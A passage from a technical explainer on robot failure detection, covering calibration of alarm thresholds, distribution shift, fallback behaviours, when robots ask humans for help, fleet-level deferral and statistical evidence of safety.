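The limit also applies to an average over cases. Suppose 80% of the rollouts take place in bright kitchens, where 2.5% of successes trigger an alarm, and 20% in dim ones, where 40% do. The overall rate is 10%, as the developer intended, but the rate in dim kitchens is four times as high. The developer could calibrate bright and dim kitchens separately, but would then need enough successful rollouts of each kind. A separate 5% limit for every home would require at least 19 successful rollouts in each one.

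The 10% false-alarm rate is also an average over calibration sets, so the rate for any one developer's threshold can be higher or lower. Suppose 100 developers each record their own 99 successful rollouts and set the alarm threshold at the 90th smallest peak. Some will record rollouts with unusually low peaks and set the threshold too low. If the rollouts are independent, about 46 developers will have a true false-alarm rate above 10%, and about six will have a rate above 15%.

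### Calibrating on failures

A developer who cares more about missed failures can apply the rank rule to failed rollouts instead. With 99 recorded failures and a 10% limit, the threshold is the 10th smallest of their peaks. A new failure would then have a 10% chance of staying at or below the threshold and going undetected.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, set the alarm this way for a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects. Limiting the share of dangers missed to ε takes as few as about 1/ε dangerous examples. The limit holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score causes more false alarms. In many of their tests, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered an alarm.

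A developer could calibrate on both successful and failed rollouts. If the successes require a threshold of at least 0.7 and the failures require one of at most 0.5, no threshold meets both requirements, and the developer needs a better score.

The limit doesn't rule out correlated misses, so it may reassure an individual driver more than a company with a large fleet, as Luo and colleagues point out. They found little correlation in two sets of real driving data.

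Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, offer a stronger guarantee that needs much more data. Their limit holds with high probability for the particular detector a developer ends up with, not just on average over many developers. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error rate in new environments by the training error rate plus this margin:

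√((*D* + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / 2*N*)

Here *N* is the number of training environments, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *D* measures how far training moved the detector from its starting point. Even if *D* were zero, the margin at 99% confidence would be about 19 percentage points with 100 environments and about 2 points with 10,000.

Farid and colleagues tested this on a drone that flew between obstacles. They used 10,000 simulated environments to prepare the detector and 10,000 more to compute the bound on its error rate. An alarm counted only if it came before the crash, and the drone needed half a second to stop. In ordinary simulated environments, the policy crashed 25.3% of the time. The detector's guaranteed error rate was 12.8%, and its measured rate was 10.1%. With obstacles hidden behind other obstacles, the policy crashed 51.4% of the time, the guaranteed error rate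 was 15.4%, and the measured rate was 12.5%.

In 30 real flights, the detector raised three false alarms and missed none of the 11 failures. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a low miss rate, because a detector that missed 20% of failures would still have about a 9% chance of catching all 11.

These figures combine false alarms and missed failures, which can mislead. Farid and colleagues give a simple mathematical example in which the detector with the lowest total error never predicts failure when failures make up 12.5% of cases or less. They therefore also derived separate bounds for the two kinds of error and let the developer give missed failures more weight.

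### Why a new home breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose that in the test kitchen, the peak scores of successful rollouts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of failed rollouts between 0.6 and 1.6. A 10% limit then gives a threshold of about 0.9. Now suppose the robot moves to a home where dim lamps either raise or lower every score by 0.2.

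| Place | Successes that trigger an alarm | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Test kitchen | 10% | 70% |
| Home that raises scores by 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Home that lowers scores by 0.2 | 0% | 50% |

The ROC-AUC is 92% in all three places because the scores of successes and failures shift together. So a detector can rank rollouts just as well in a new home even if its threshold is wrong there. The home with lower scores is probably the more dangerous of the two. The detector misses half of the failures there, but the owner hears no false alarms and may conclude that the robot is doing well.

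Published tests show similar problems. Römer and colleagues set their thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration peaks, which should give a false alarm rate of about 10%. In the tests described earlier, the actual rate was 19% for VFD and over 40% for the two detectors of unfamiliar observations. The altered scenes probably explain much of the excess, and small calibration sets may explain part of it.

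Lee and Har calibrated their detectors on 50 successful rollouts in unaltered scenes, then kept the same thresholds when they moved the objects. On the spatial tasks, entropy across planned positions had an ROC-AUC of 83.7% but a balanced accuracy of only 62.8%. The detector either caught fewer than 40% of failures or raised false alarms on more than 60% of successes. A threshold chosen for the altered scenes would probably have done better.

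The assumption can also fail gradually even if the robot stays in the same kitchen. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing conditions, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as causes, and recommends recalibrating over long periods of use. Updating the policy may also require a new threshold, because the update can change the policy's internal features and the robot's movements.

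Park and colleagues write that exchangeability holds "approximately" when they calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones. They add that calibrating this way is standard practice, since nobody has rollouts of the unseen tasks in advance. But without a measure of how close the approximation is, a developer can't use it to set a limit on false alarms.

If a developer calibrates the alarm on one successful rollout from each of 99 randomly chosen homes, a successful rollout from another randomly chosen home is exchangeable with them. The 10% limit then covers homes the developer has never visited, as long as they come from the same population. The limit is an average over homes, so the false alarm rate in any one home could be much higher.

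### Reweighting the old scores

Developers can reweight old scores in much the same way as test results, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows.

Suppose 90 of the 99 rollouts were in bright light and nine in dim light, but the new household uses dim light for half of its tasks. Each dim rollout then counts ten times as much as each bright one, and the threshold becomes a weighted version of the 90th smallest peak. If the household used only dim light, the bright rollouts would have zero weight, and the threshold would be the largest of the nine dim peaks.

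Weighting leaves less usable data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that it makes the actual error rate more variable, and gives a rule of thumb for the effective sample size. When dim rollouts count ten times as much, the 99 rollouts have an effective sample size of only about 33.

The conditions for reweighting test results apply here too. *JAWS* (2022) formally requires the calibration data to cover whatever occurs in the new setting, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. The developer must also know or estimate the weights, which is easy for two kinds of lighting but much harder for whole camera images.

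### Adjusting the threshold after errors

A detector can also adjust its threshold during use. After each successful task, it changes the threshold by η(*error* − α), where *error* is 1 if there was a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.09, and a success without one lowers it by 0.01. The threshold therefore stays level on average when one in ten successful tasks triggers a false alarm.

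In the home that raises all scores by 0.2, the threshold should move from 0.9 to 1.1. On average, this program would make nine-tenths of that change in about 22 successful tasks, or roughly a day of use at 20 tasks a day.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on the error rate for this kind of adjustment without assuming exchangeability. If scores lie between 0 and *B*, the error rate over any *W* consecutive cases is at most α + (*B* + η)/(η*W*). With the values above and *B* = 1, that is 21% over 100 cases and 11.1% over 1,000. The formula gives no useful limit for any single case, so the errors could all come in the first few days in a new home.

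They applied the method to forecast errors instead of false alarms. In a highway simulation, a network predicted how close the nearest vehicle would soon be, and a program adjusted a safety margin based on recent forecast errors. When the predicted closeness plus the margin exceeded a fixed threshold, the car switched from a fast policy to a cautious one. The guarantee assumes that cautious driving eventually makes the forecasts more accurate.

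Huang and colleagues trained the policies at 20 to 30 metres per second, then allowed speeds up to 50. Each drive ended after a collision or 40 seconds. At the higher speeds, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average, while the switching car lasted 34.9 seconds but drove about 30% slower. They also trained a policy that received the margin as an input and could learn when to slow down, but it lasted only 20.1 seconds, less than the switching car.

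All such adjustment depends on finding out which decisions were wrong. The highway program can compare its forecast with the actual distance a moment later. But if the tea robot stops after an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have spilled the tea. In their drone tests, Farid and colleagues checked whether alarms were right by flying again without the detector, but doing the same with boiling water in a home would be dangerous.

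### Calibrating on altered scenes

Another option is to create some of the likely changes in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the SAFE detector and adds *contrast sets*, which are rollouts of familiar tasks with deliberate changes. A change might be placing a soft toy next to the cube the robot has to pick up, or rewording "pick up the cube" as "grab the cube". The policy runs again under each change, and the new rollouts help train and calibrate the detector.

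The detector was also tested under further changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table gives percentages averaged over nine false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

| Test | SAFE, F1 | SAFECAST, F1 | Alarm on every rollout, F1 | SAFE, ROC-AUC | SAFECAST, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
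| Simulation, π0 | 71.3 | 75.3 | 52.7 | 32.7 | 44.7 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 85.9 | 87.3 | 83.1 | 59.4 | 80.1 |
| Real arm, π0 | 40.9 | 54.1 | 73.2 | 26.3 | 38.1 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 74.8 | 80.5 | 76.5 | 55.0 | 66.6 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every row, although the large ROC-AUC gain for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured the area under only the part of the curve that their chosen limits reached, so their ROC-AUC figures aren't comparable with those of other detectors, and a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a detector did worse than guessing.

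The results for π0 on the real arm are still poor. At the 10% limit, SAFECAST's F1 was 30.3%, so if at least half of its alarms were right, it caught only about a fifth of the failures. Raising an alarm on every rollout would have given a higher F1, partly because more than half of the rollouts failed.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a detector for π0 entirely in simulation and calibrated it on altered rollouts of the real arm. Its F1 was 52.3%, versus 47.8% for a detector trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real rollouts. Training in simulation could save a developer considerable work, because calibration takes fewer rollouts than training. But the real calibration data for π0 contained only 23 successes, too few for the rank rule to support a limit below about 4%.

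More kinds of change didn't always help. In simulation, contrast sets made from changes in lighting, table texture and sentence structure generally did worse than those made from the original distracting objects and rewordings. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore exchangeability, and that the detector may still do badly under changes outside its contrast sets.

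### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that meets its limit exactly can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot fails at 2% of its tasks, and its detector catches 90% of failures and raises an alarm in 5% of successful tasks. Over 1,000 tasks:

- The robot fails 20 times, and the detector catches 18 of those failures.
- The robot succeeds 980 times, and the detector raises an alarm in 49 of those tasks.

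The owner gets 67 alarms, of which 18 (27%) are real. If a household gives its robot 20 tasks a day, it gets these alarms over 50 days, which is more than one a day, with a real one about every three days.

A 5% limit applies to the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. It does not mean that each alarm is 95% likely to be right, because the share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the robot fails. *SAFE* comes close to this misreading when it describes a score that leaves the conformal band as grounds to declare a failure with "nominal confidence" of one minus the limit.

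Test results can hide this problem because researchers often choose conditions in which policies often fail. If half of the 1,000 tasks failed, the same detector would raise 450 real alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right. If the robot failed at only 0.2% of tasks, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real. As a policy improves, it therefore needs a detector with fewer false alarms, or the robot's owner will have less reason to believe each alarm.

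To make half of the alarms real at a 2% failure rate, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 5% of successful tasks to about 1.8% without catching fewer failures. Whether 18 warnings justify 49 needless interruptions depends on what the robot is carrying. They might for boiling water but not for socks, so a developer could set a lower alarm threshold for tasks that involve heat, blades or medicine.

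## What a robot does when it is unsure

An alarm only helps if the robot then does something safer than carrying on. Stopping is usually the right choice for a factory arm behind a fence, but it can be dangerous for other robots. A robot that freezes while carrying hot tea may be holding it over somebody's lap, a drone that stops its motors in flight falls, and a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step may topple over.

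How a robot stops also matters. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki with a robot arm carrying water. On one path, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the stopping program took the liquid's motion into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. For a robot that moves at half a metre per second and brakes steadily, the extra 0.14 seconds would add about 3.5 centimetres to the stopping distance, which matters little if the robot has the room.

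### Failing a task safely

Tsai and colleagues call it *safe non-completion* when a robot fails its task but still protects the people and things around it. If the tea robot can't reach the table, it might set the cup down on the counter, well away from the edge, and tell its owner.

A robot can easily refuse a task it hasn't started, but once it is holding something, it has to deal with the load before it can abandon the task. The same is true when it gets a new instruction. If the owner calls the robot to the front door while it is carrying tea, it should put the tea down first.

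The alarm must also come early enough for the robot to respond safely. Suppose a toddler will walk into the tea robot's path in two seconds. The robot may spend up to a second finishing its current action chunk, and a gentle stop takes another 0.87 seconds, leaving 0.13 seconds to spare. If the failure detector waits for another high score before raising the alarm, the robot will not have time to stop gently, so it can no longer avoid the toddler without spilling the tea.

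The time a robot needs to stop safely depends on what it is carrying. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that makes the same delivery with an empty container and then with one full of water. When somebody steps in front of it, its usual stop works with the empty container but throws water at the person from the full one. A gentler stop would avoid both a collision and a spill if it began earlier. If it is too late for that, the robot should prioritize avoiding the person over limiting the spill.

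One proposed test of whether a robot acts in time uses a container of water and a padded moving obstacle. The testers vary the load, the grip of the floor and the free space, and find the last moment at which the robot can still respond safely. They then let the robot choose when to act and check whether it does so before that moment. A robot could pass by reacting faster or by driving more slowly when the container is full.

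### The choices after an alarm

Depending on the problem, the tea robot has several options:

| Response | For the tea robot | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Halve its speed | The goal is wrong, such as serving peanuts to an allergic guest |
| Look again | Move the camera to see behind a chair | The camera can't detect the hazard |
| Retreat | Go back the way it came | A person or pet has moved in behind it |
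| Switch to a fallback | Put the cup on a clear counter | Every suitable surface is full, or too far away |
| Ask | "This table or the one by the window?" | Nobody is there, or nobody knows the answer |
| Hand over | Let a remote operator steer | No operator is free, or the connection drops |

A robot's response should depend on why it is unsure. Asking the owner helps when an instruction is ambiguous, but it won't help the robot grip a wet glass. Looking again helps only if there is more to see. The robot can also try several responses in turn. For example, a robot carrying a cup might slow down, look behind a chair, find the way blocked, and put the cup on the counter before asking what to do.

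These responses act at different levels. Kim and colleagues propose two safety gates. The first checks the robot's plan and makes the robot plan again if the plan is unsafe. The second filters the commands to the motors as a last resort. This filter can slow an arm within milliseconds, but it can't detect that the robot has misunderstood an instruction, such as which table its owner meant.

### Preparing an escape in advance

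Choosing a safe fallback can require a lot of reasoning about the scene, and large models are slow. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) present FORTRESS, a system that does the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. They tested it mainly on drones that had to break off a flight and land on a roof.

During normal flight, FORTRESS prepares three things:

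1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and marks places that match a written description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". The program converts these into positions in space and stores them.
2. Another large model lists general kinds of danger for the setting, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature".
3. An embedding model turns each danger, and many descriptions of safe scenes, into lists of numbers. The program then sets a threshold for each danger, so that all but a small share of the safe scenes are farther from it than the threshold.

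Suppose 95 of 100 safe descriptions are at least 0.4 away from "Worker Injury". With a 5% limit, a new description 0.3 away counts as unsafe. In one example, FORTRESS treats a ladder as safe but a person standing on it as unsafe, although neither the person nor the ladder is dangerous alone.

When a separate monitor raises the alarm, the robot describes the objects around possible positions and compares them with the stored dangers. A planner then searches for a route to one of the stored places, trying to keep the route's most dangerous point as safe as possible. If it finds no safe route, it tries another place.

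On the drone's hardware, the checks against the stored dangers took 0.011 seconds on average and the route planning 1.28 seconds. The preparation took much longer: 5.8 seconds to find landing places, 3.7 to 15.7 seconds to list dangers, and 3.9 to 5.4 seconds to set the thresholds. If the drone started preparing only after the alarm and did the steps one at a time, it would need another 13 to 27 seconds.

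Ganai and colleagues also measured how well FORTRESS separated safe from unsafe descriptions. They used artificial descriptions for boats and cars, and real ones from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The table gives balanced accuracy, in per cent, for about ten kinds of danger in each setting.

| Method | Boats | Cars | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97 | 89 | 73 |
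| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72 | 78 | 90 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81 | 90 | 66 |
| Asking o3-mini whether the scene is safe | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| Asking o4-mini whether the scene is safe | 76 | 86 | 85 |

FORTRESS reached 90% or more in every setting, but with a different embedding model each time. A developer would have to know in advance which one to use. With Voyage AI embeddings throughout, FORTRESS averaged 86%, barely better than the 84% from asking o3-mini directly. Its main advantage is therefore speed, since o3-mini took 3.2 seconds per answer and a planner has to check many positions.

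In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe plan more than 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, every roof had something unsafe on it. Ganai and colleagues compared it with adapted versions of two earlier systems. One avoided collisions but didn't consider what the objects on a roof were, so it planned landings near a fire engine or a rooftop party. The other kept 4 metres away from every object it detected, dangerous or not, and often found nowhere to land.

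A home robot could use the same approach by keeping an updated list of clear surfaces where it could put down a cup. But FORTRESS plans where a vehicle goes, not how an arm handles a load. It also depends on an object detector, which may identify a jar without detecting that its lid is loose. Engineers still have to write the fallback strategies, and the safety distance around a hazard is fixed, so it doesn't grow on a slippery floor or in strong wind. Finally, FORTRESS relies on another program to detect failures and trigger it, so it can't respond to a failure that goes undetected.

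### Treating unfamiliar outcomes as unsafe

A robot might not need an emergency plan if it turned back before reaching a situation it couldn't handle. A *latent safety filter* is meant to make it do this, using a world model that, like the one in the Foresight detector, predicts an embedding of the result of each possible action. A classifier trained on labelled failures then gives each embedding a safety margin, where a negative margin means failure.

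The filter scores the current state *z* by the smallest margin the robot would meet from then on if it always took the safest action. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the score is:

*V*(*z*) = min{margin of *z*, highest *V* among the possible next states}

Suppose an arm is about to take a block from a wobbly tower. The tower's current margin is 3, and the three possible actions lead to states with scores of 1, −2 and −4. The current score is min{3, 1} = 1, so the robot can still avoid a collapse by choosing the first action. If its policy proposes the second action, the filter uses an action from a fallback policy trained to keep the score high instead.

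A safety filter that relies on a world model works only if the model's predictions are right. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of two zones. The training data contained no cases of the car entering one of these zones. For a route into that zone, the world model predicted that the car would jump out to a safe place, so the filter would classify the dangerous route as safe.

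Checking whether the predicted scene looks familiar wouldn't catch this mistake, because a car in a safe place looks normal. So Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about the change from one state to the next. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, then measure how much the networks disagree. As in the vase example, they subtract the average entropy from the total so that ordinary randomness doesn't count as missing knowledge.

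If the disagreement *u* exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure. The new margin is:

min{ordinary margin, κ(ε − *u*)}

Here κ is a positive number that sets how heavily disagreement counts. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a predicted state with an ordinary margin of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.9 gets a margin of min{0.8, −0.4} = −0.4. Because the filter predicts several steps ahead, it also avoids earlier actions that would leave the robot unable to avoid such states.

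Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and on a real arm. In one task, a person played Jenga by steering the arm remotely, and the training data lacked most of the ways the tower can fall. They report that the filter intervened before failures and brought the robot back to familiar states, even though the filter's world model was trained on limited data.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction on familiar recordings, so it limits how often the filter rejects familiar changes but doesn't guarantee that the filter will reject unfamiliar ones.

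Too much caution could be a worse problem in a new home. Many harmless actions may be unfamiliar, and if the networks disagree about all of them, every option gets a negative score. The filter can then only choose the least unfamiliar action, which may not be the safest. A robot that avoids everything new also can't learn that most of it is harmless unless a person helps.

### Asking which action the owner meant

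A robot can resolve an unclear instruction by asking a short question, but it is difficult to make it ask only when necessary. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo to address this problem. KnowNo uses a language model to propose actions and conformal prediction to decide which of them remain plausible.

Suppose the owner says "Bring me the cup" and the counter has a blue cup, a white cup and a glass. The language model lists the possible actions and gives each a probability:

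- bring the blue cup: 48%
- bring the white cup: 41%
- bring the glass: 6%
- something else: 5%

The developer has already collected instructions whose right answers are known and used the model's probabilities for those answers to set a cut-off. If the cut-off is 30%, the blue and white cups both remain in the *prediction set*, the group of actions that meet the cut-off, so the robot asks, "The blue cup or the white one?" If the owner had said "the blue cup" and the model had given that action 94%, only that action would have remained, and the robot would have fetched the cup without asking.

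With an 85% target, the set should include a right action for at least 85% of new instructions, provided they resemble the old ones. If the language model is poor, the cut-off has to be low to meet that target, so many actions stay in the set and the robot asks about nearly everything.

The target also allows the right answer to be missing from up to 15% of sets, or up to three a day for a household that gives its robot 20 daily tasks. Most of these mistakes would probably be harmless, such as bringing the wrong cup. As with alarm thresholds, a developer could set a stricter target for medicines.

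Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) also point out, in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whichever action the owner chooses. If the owner answers "the white one", the robot may still drop the cup because its policy has no reliable grasp for it.

### Acting, asking or handing over

The system that Yuan and colleagues built checks whether the policy can do what the owner wants before the robot moves. It works like this:

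1. Draw ten possible plans from the policy.
2. Use a world model to predict the result of each plan.
3. Have a vision-language model describe each result in words, and merge the descriptions that mean the same.
4. Add the option "none of the above".
5. Use a vision-language model to give each option a probability, and keep those above a calibrated cut-off.

If one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy apparently can't do the task, and the robot asks a person to correct its movements by remote control.

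Models tend to choose "none of the above" too rarely. In one example, the owner says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten plans put it in the right-hand hole. A model that only compares the plans with the instruction may assign a very high probability to the right-hand hole because every plan uses it.

Yuan and colleagues therefore split the judgement into steps. The model first lists what the owner might mean and how likely each meaning is, then judges the plans under each meaning. If it gives a 70% chance that the owner is right-handed, it assigns 70% to the right-hand hole and 30% to "none of the above", because none of the plans would suit a left-handed owner.

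They also use a stricter rule than KnowNo. KnowNo aims to keep at least one acceptable action in the set, so when the owner might have meant either of two actions, it can keep only one, and the robot guesses. The stricter rule aims to keep every acceptable action, so the robot asks instead.

On a real arm, they tested putting a cup into one of two bins and fitting a block into one of two holes. For the cup task with ambiguous instructions, success rates over 20 trials were:

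| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% |
| Model chooses among plans, without calibration | 50% |
| Calibrated model that can ask questions | 65% |
| The same, after learning from human corrections | 80% |

Each improvement is only three trials out of 20, so its size is uncertain, but the overall gain is large. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, but real owners won't keep to that list. The method also assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are accurate, which is least likely in unfamiliar settings.

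Yuan and colleagues train a small network on human corrections to predict the difference between the policy's action and the human's. The robot can then apply this correction to half of its plans and leave the other half unchanged, which helps it keep its old abilities. This changes the mix of plans, so the developer has to calibrate the cut-off again.

They compared how much human help their method and two older ones needed. With HG-DAgger, a person watches and takes over whenever they see fit. With EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when the policies in an ensemble disagree. The figures are the average share of time steps that needed human help.

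| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger probably asks more often partly because its policies can disagree about harmless details, such as which side of a cup to grip. The comparison understates how much time questions take, because Yuan and colleagues count each one as a single time step, although a person may need many seconds to read and answer it. But HG-DAgger's figures leave out all the time its operator spends watching.

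With ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues introduced in 2021, a robot requests a human takeover when its situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is likely to fail. The developer sets how much human help is available, and the program adjusts its thresholds for requesting help to match. After a takeover, the robot trains on what the person did, so it should need less help in similar situations later.

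A budget lets a company plan its staffing, and the separate estimate of failure can catch risky moments in familiar scenes. But the budget reflects how many people are available, not how dangerous the work is. If the robot moves to a harder home and its budget stays the same, its thresholds have to rise, so it must handle alone some situations it would previously have handed to a person.

The timing of a request matters too. Yuan and colleagues' system checks its plans two or three times per task, for example before grasping the cup and again before placing it. A robot that asks before grasping can wait for hours without harm, but one that asks while holding boiling water needs somewhere to put the water down before it can wait.

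### When a whole fleet asks for help

The detector in the earlier example raised 67 alarms per 1,000 tasks. A fleet that does 20,000 tasks a day would raise 1,340. If each alarm takes a person three minutes, handling them all would take 67 hours a day, or six hours each for about 11 people. They would spend 49 of those hours on the 980 false alarms. The detector would also miss 40 failures a day.

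A company might still accept this workload for robots that do useful work. If an average task takes ten minutes, the robots work about 3,300 hours a day, so human help adds 2% to that time. But if the robots failed less often and the detector stayed the same, the workload would hardly fall, because most of it comes from false alarms.

The bigger problem is that alarms don't arrive evenly. Spread evenly over 16 hours, 1,340 alarms come to about 84 an hour, which five operators can handle at 20 each. But if the rate triples to 251 an hour at breakfast, about 150 robots will be waiting after one hour, and the last of them will wait around an hour and a half. Sinha and colleagues warn that too much deferral can overwhelm operators and cause delays. Such delays can become a hazard if robots don't have a safe way to wait.

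The robots also share a policy, so one cause can make many of them ask for help at once. Something like this happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. News reports described the cars standing still at junctions and in traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo, but so many requests came in within a short time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

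The self-driving cars' fallback, waiting for confirmation, was reasonable for a single dark traffic light. One car waiting half a minute at a junction is a nuisance, but many cars waiting at once can block the streets for everybody, possibly including fire engines and ambulances. Whether it is safe for a robot to stop can therefore depend on how many others are stopping too.

An average request rate is little help in preparing for a surge in requests. Suppose 1,000 robots each ask an operator for help once a day, and each request takes three minutes. On an ordinary day, that is 50 hours of work. If a faulty update makes all of them ask within the same ten minutes, handling every request in that time would take at least 300 operators.

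A shared cause can also make the requests easier to answer. Once somebody knows that the power is out, the company can tell every car. Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. A household robot company could likewise send one answer about a new kettle design to all 1,000 robots. But somebody must first notice that the requests have a common cause, and if the answer is wrong for some homes, the company will have sent the same mistake to all of those homes.

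### Caution and usefulness

A robot that never moves will not spill tea on anyone, but it will not do any useful work either. Tsai and colleagues therefore want tests to measure useful work as well as safety, and to distinguish safe non-completion from needless refusal. They also argue that if a person steps in during a test, the report should call it a rescue and not credit the robot with preventing the accident. Otherwise a robot could look safe in a laboratory with one attentive supervisor per robot, but do much worse in a fleet where one supervisor watches 50 robots.

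Simple arithmetic can help decide when asking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, 27% of alarms are real. If the robot is carrying socks and somebody would need one minute to pick them up after a failure, ignoring an alarm wastes 0.27 minutes on average. Asking takes three minutes, so the robot should keep going. If it is carrying boiling water and one real failure in ten would scald somebody, ignoring an alarm carries a 2.7% chance of a burn. Nearly everyone would accept a three-minute interruption to avoid that risk.

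The same alarm can therefore call for different responses, depending on what the robot is carrying. A robot carrying socks can try again, but one carrying a pan of boiling water should put it down at the nearest safe place and then ask for help. Since a failure score doesn't measure harm, the robot needs a separate way to identify what it is carrying.

The downside of caution also depends on what happens after the robot declines. A healthy adult can fetch the tea with little trouble, but a person who bought the robot because their hands shake may try to carry the hot cup themselves, and could be more likely to spill it than the robot was.

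## Showing that a robot is safe when situations cannot be listed

Alarms and fallbacks make harm less likely, but a company that wants to sell the tea robot still has to show how unlikely harm is. The obvious way is to run the robot many times and count the accidents. A short calculation gives the strongest safety claim that an accident-free record can support.

### What a clean record can prove

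Suppose the robot has a dangerous failure with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance of completing *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tasks without a failure, for example, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

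To support a claim of less than one failure per million tasks, the robot must complete three million tasks without a failure. At ten minutes each, that would take one robot 57 years. The fleet of 1,000 robots would need only five months, but by then it would already be working in people's homes.

A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tasks. The robot also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million tasks without a failure, compared with 74% if it is ten times safer.

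*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just putting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

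They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo's driverless taxis now add about 50 million miles every three months. At that rate, they cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But those taxis are already in public service, so the faster pace doesn't solve the problem of proving safety before release.

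The calculation also leaves out everything the developer knew before testing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher argues that it is more realistic to ask what driving adds to earlier evidence, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first.

Suppose design work makes a developer 90% sure that a robot fails once in 10 million tasks, and leaves a 10% chance that a design mistake makes it fail once in 100,000. After 300,000 tasks without a failure, the chance of the mistake falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The rule of three required ten times as many tasks. But the result depends on the initial 90%, which an engineer can justify much more easily for a force limit than for a learned policy.

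### Why the number of homes matters

The rule of three assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks in the same home are not. The robot's thousandth trip to the same table adds little to what the developer learned from the first few hundred.

In the extreme case, the policy is dangerous in some homes, perhaps those with glass tables, and never fails in the others. Each home then counts as one trial. If *H* randomly chosen homes produce no failures, the upper bound on the share of dangerous homes is about 3/*H*, no matter how many tasks the robot does in each.

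At 20 tasks a day in each home, robots in 100 homes would take about four years to complete three million tasks without a safety failure, and the policy could still be dangerous in up to 3% of homes. The same number of tasks spread across 3,000 homes would take 50 days and lower that limit to 0.1%.

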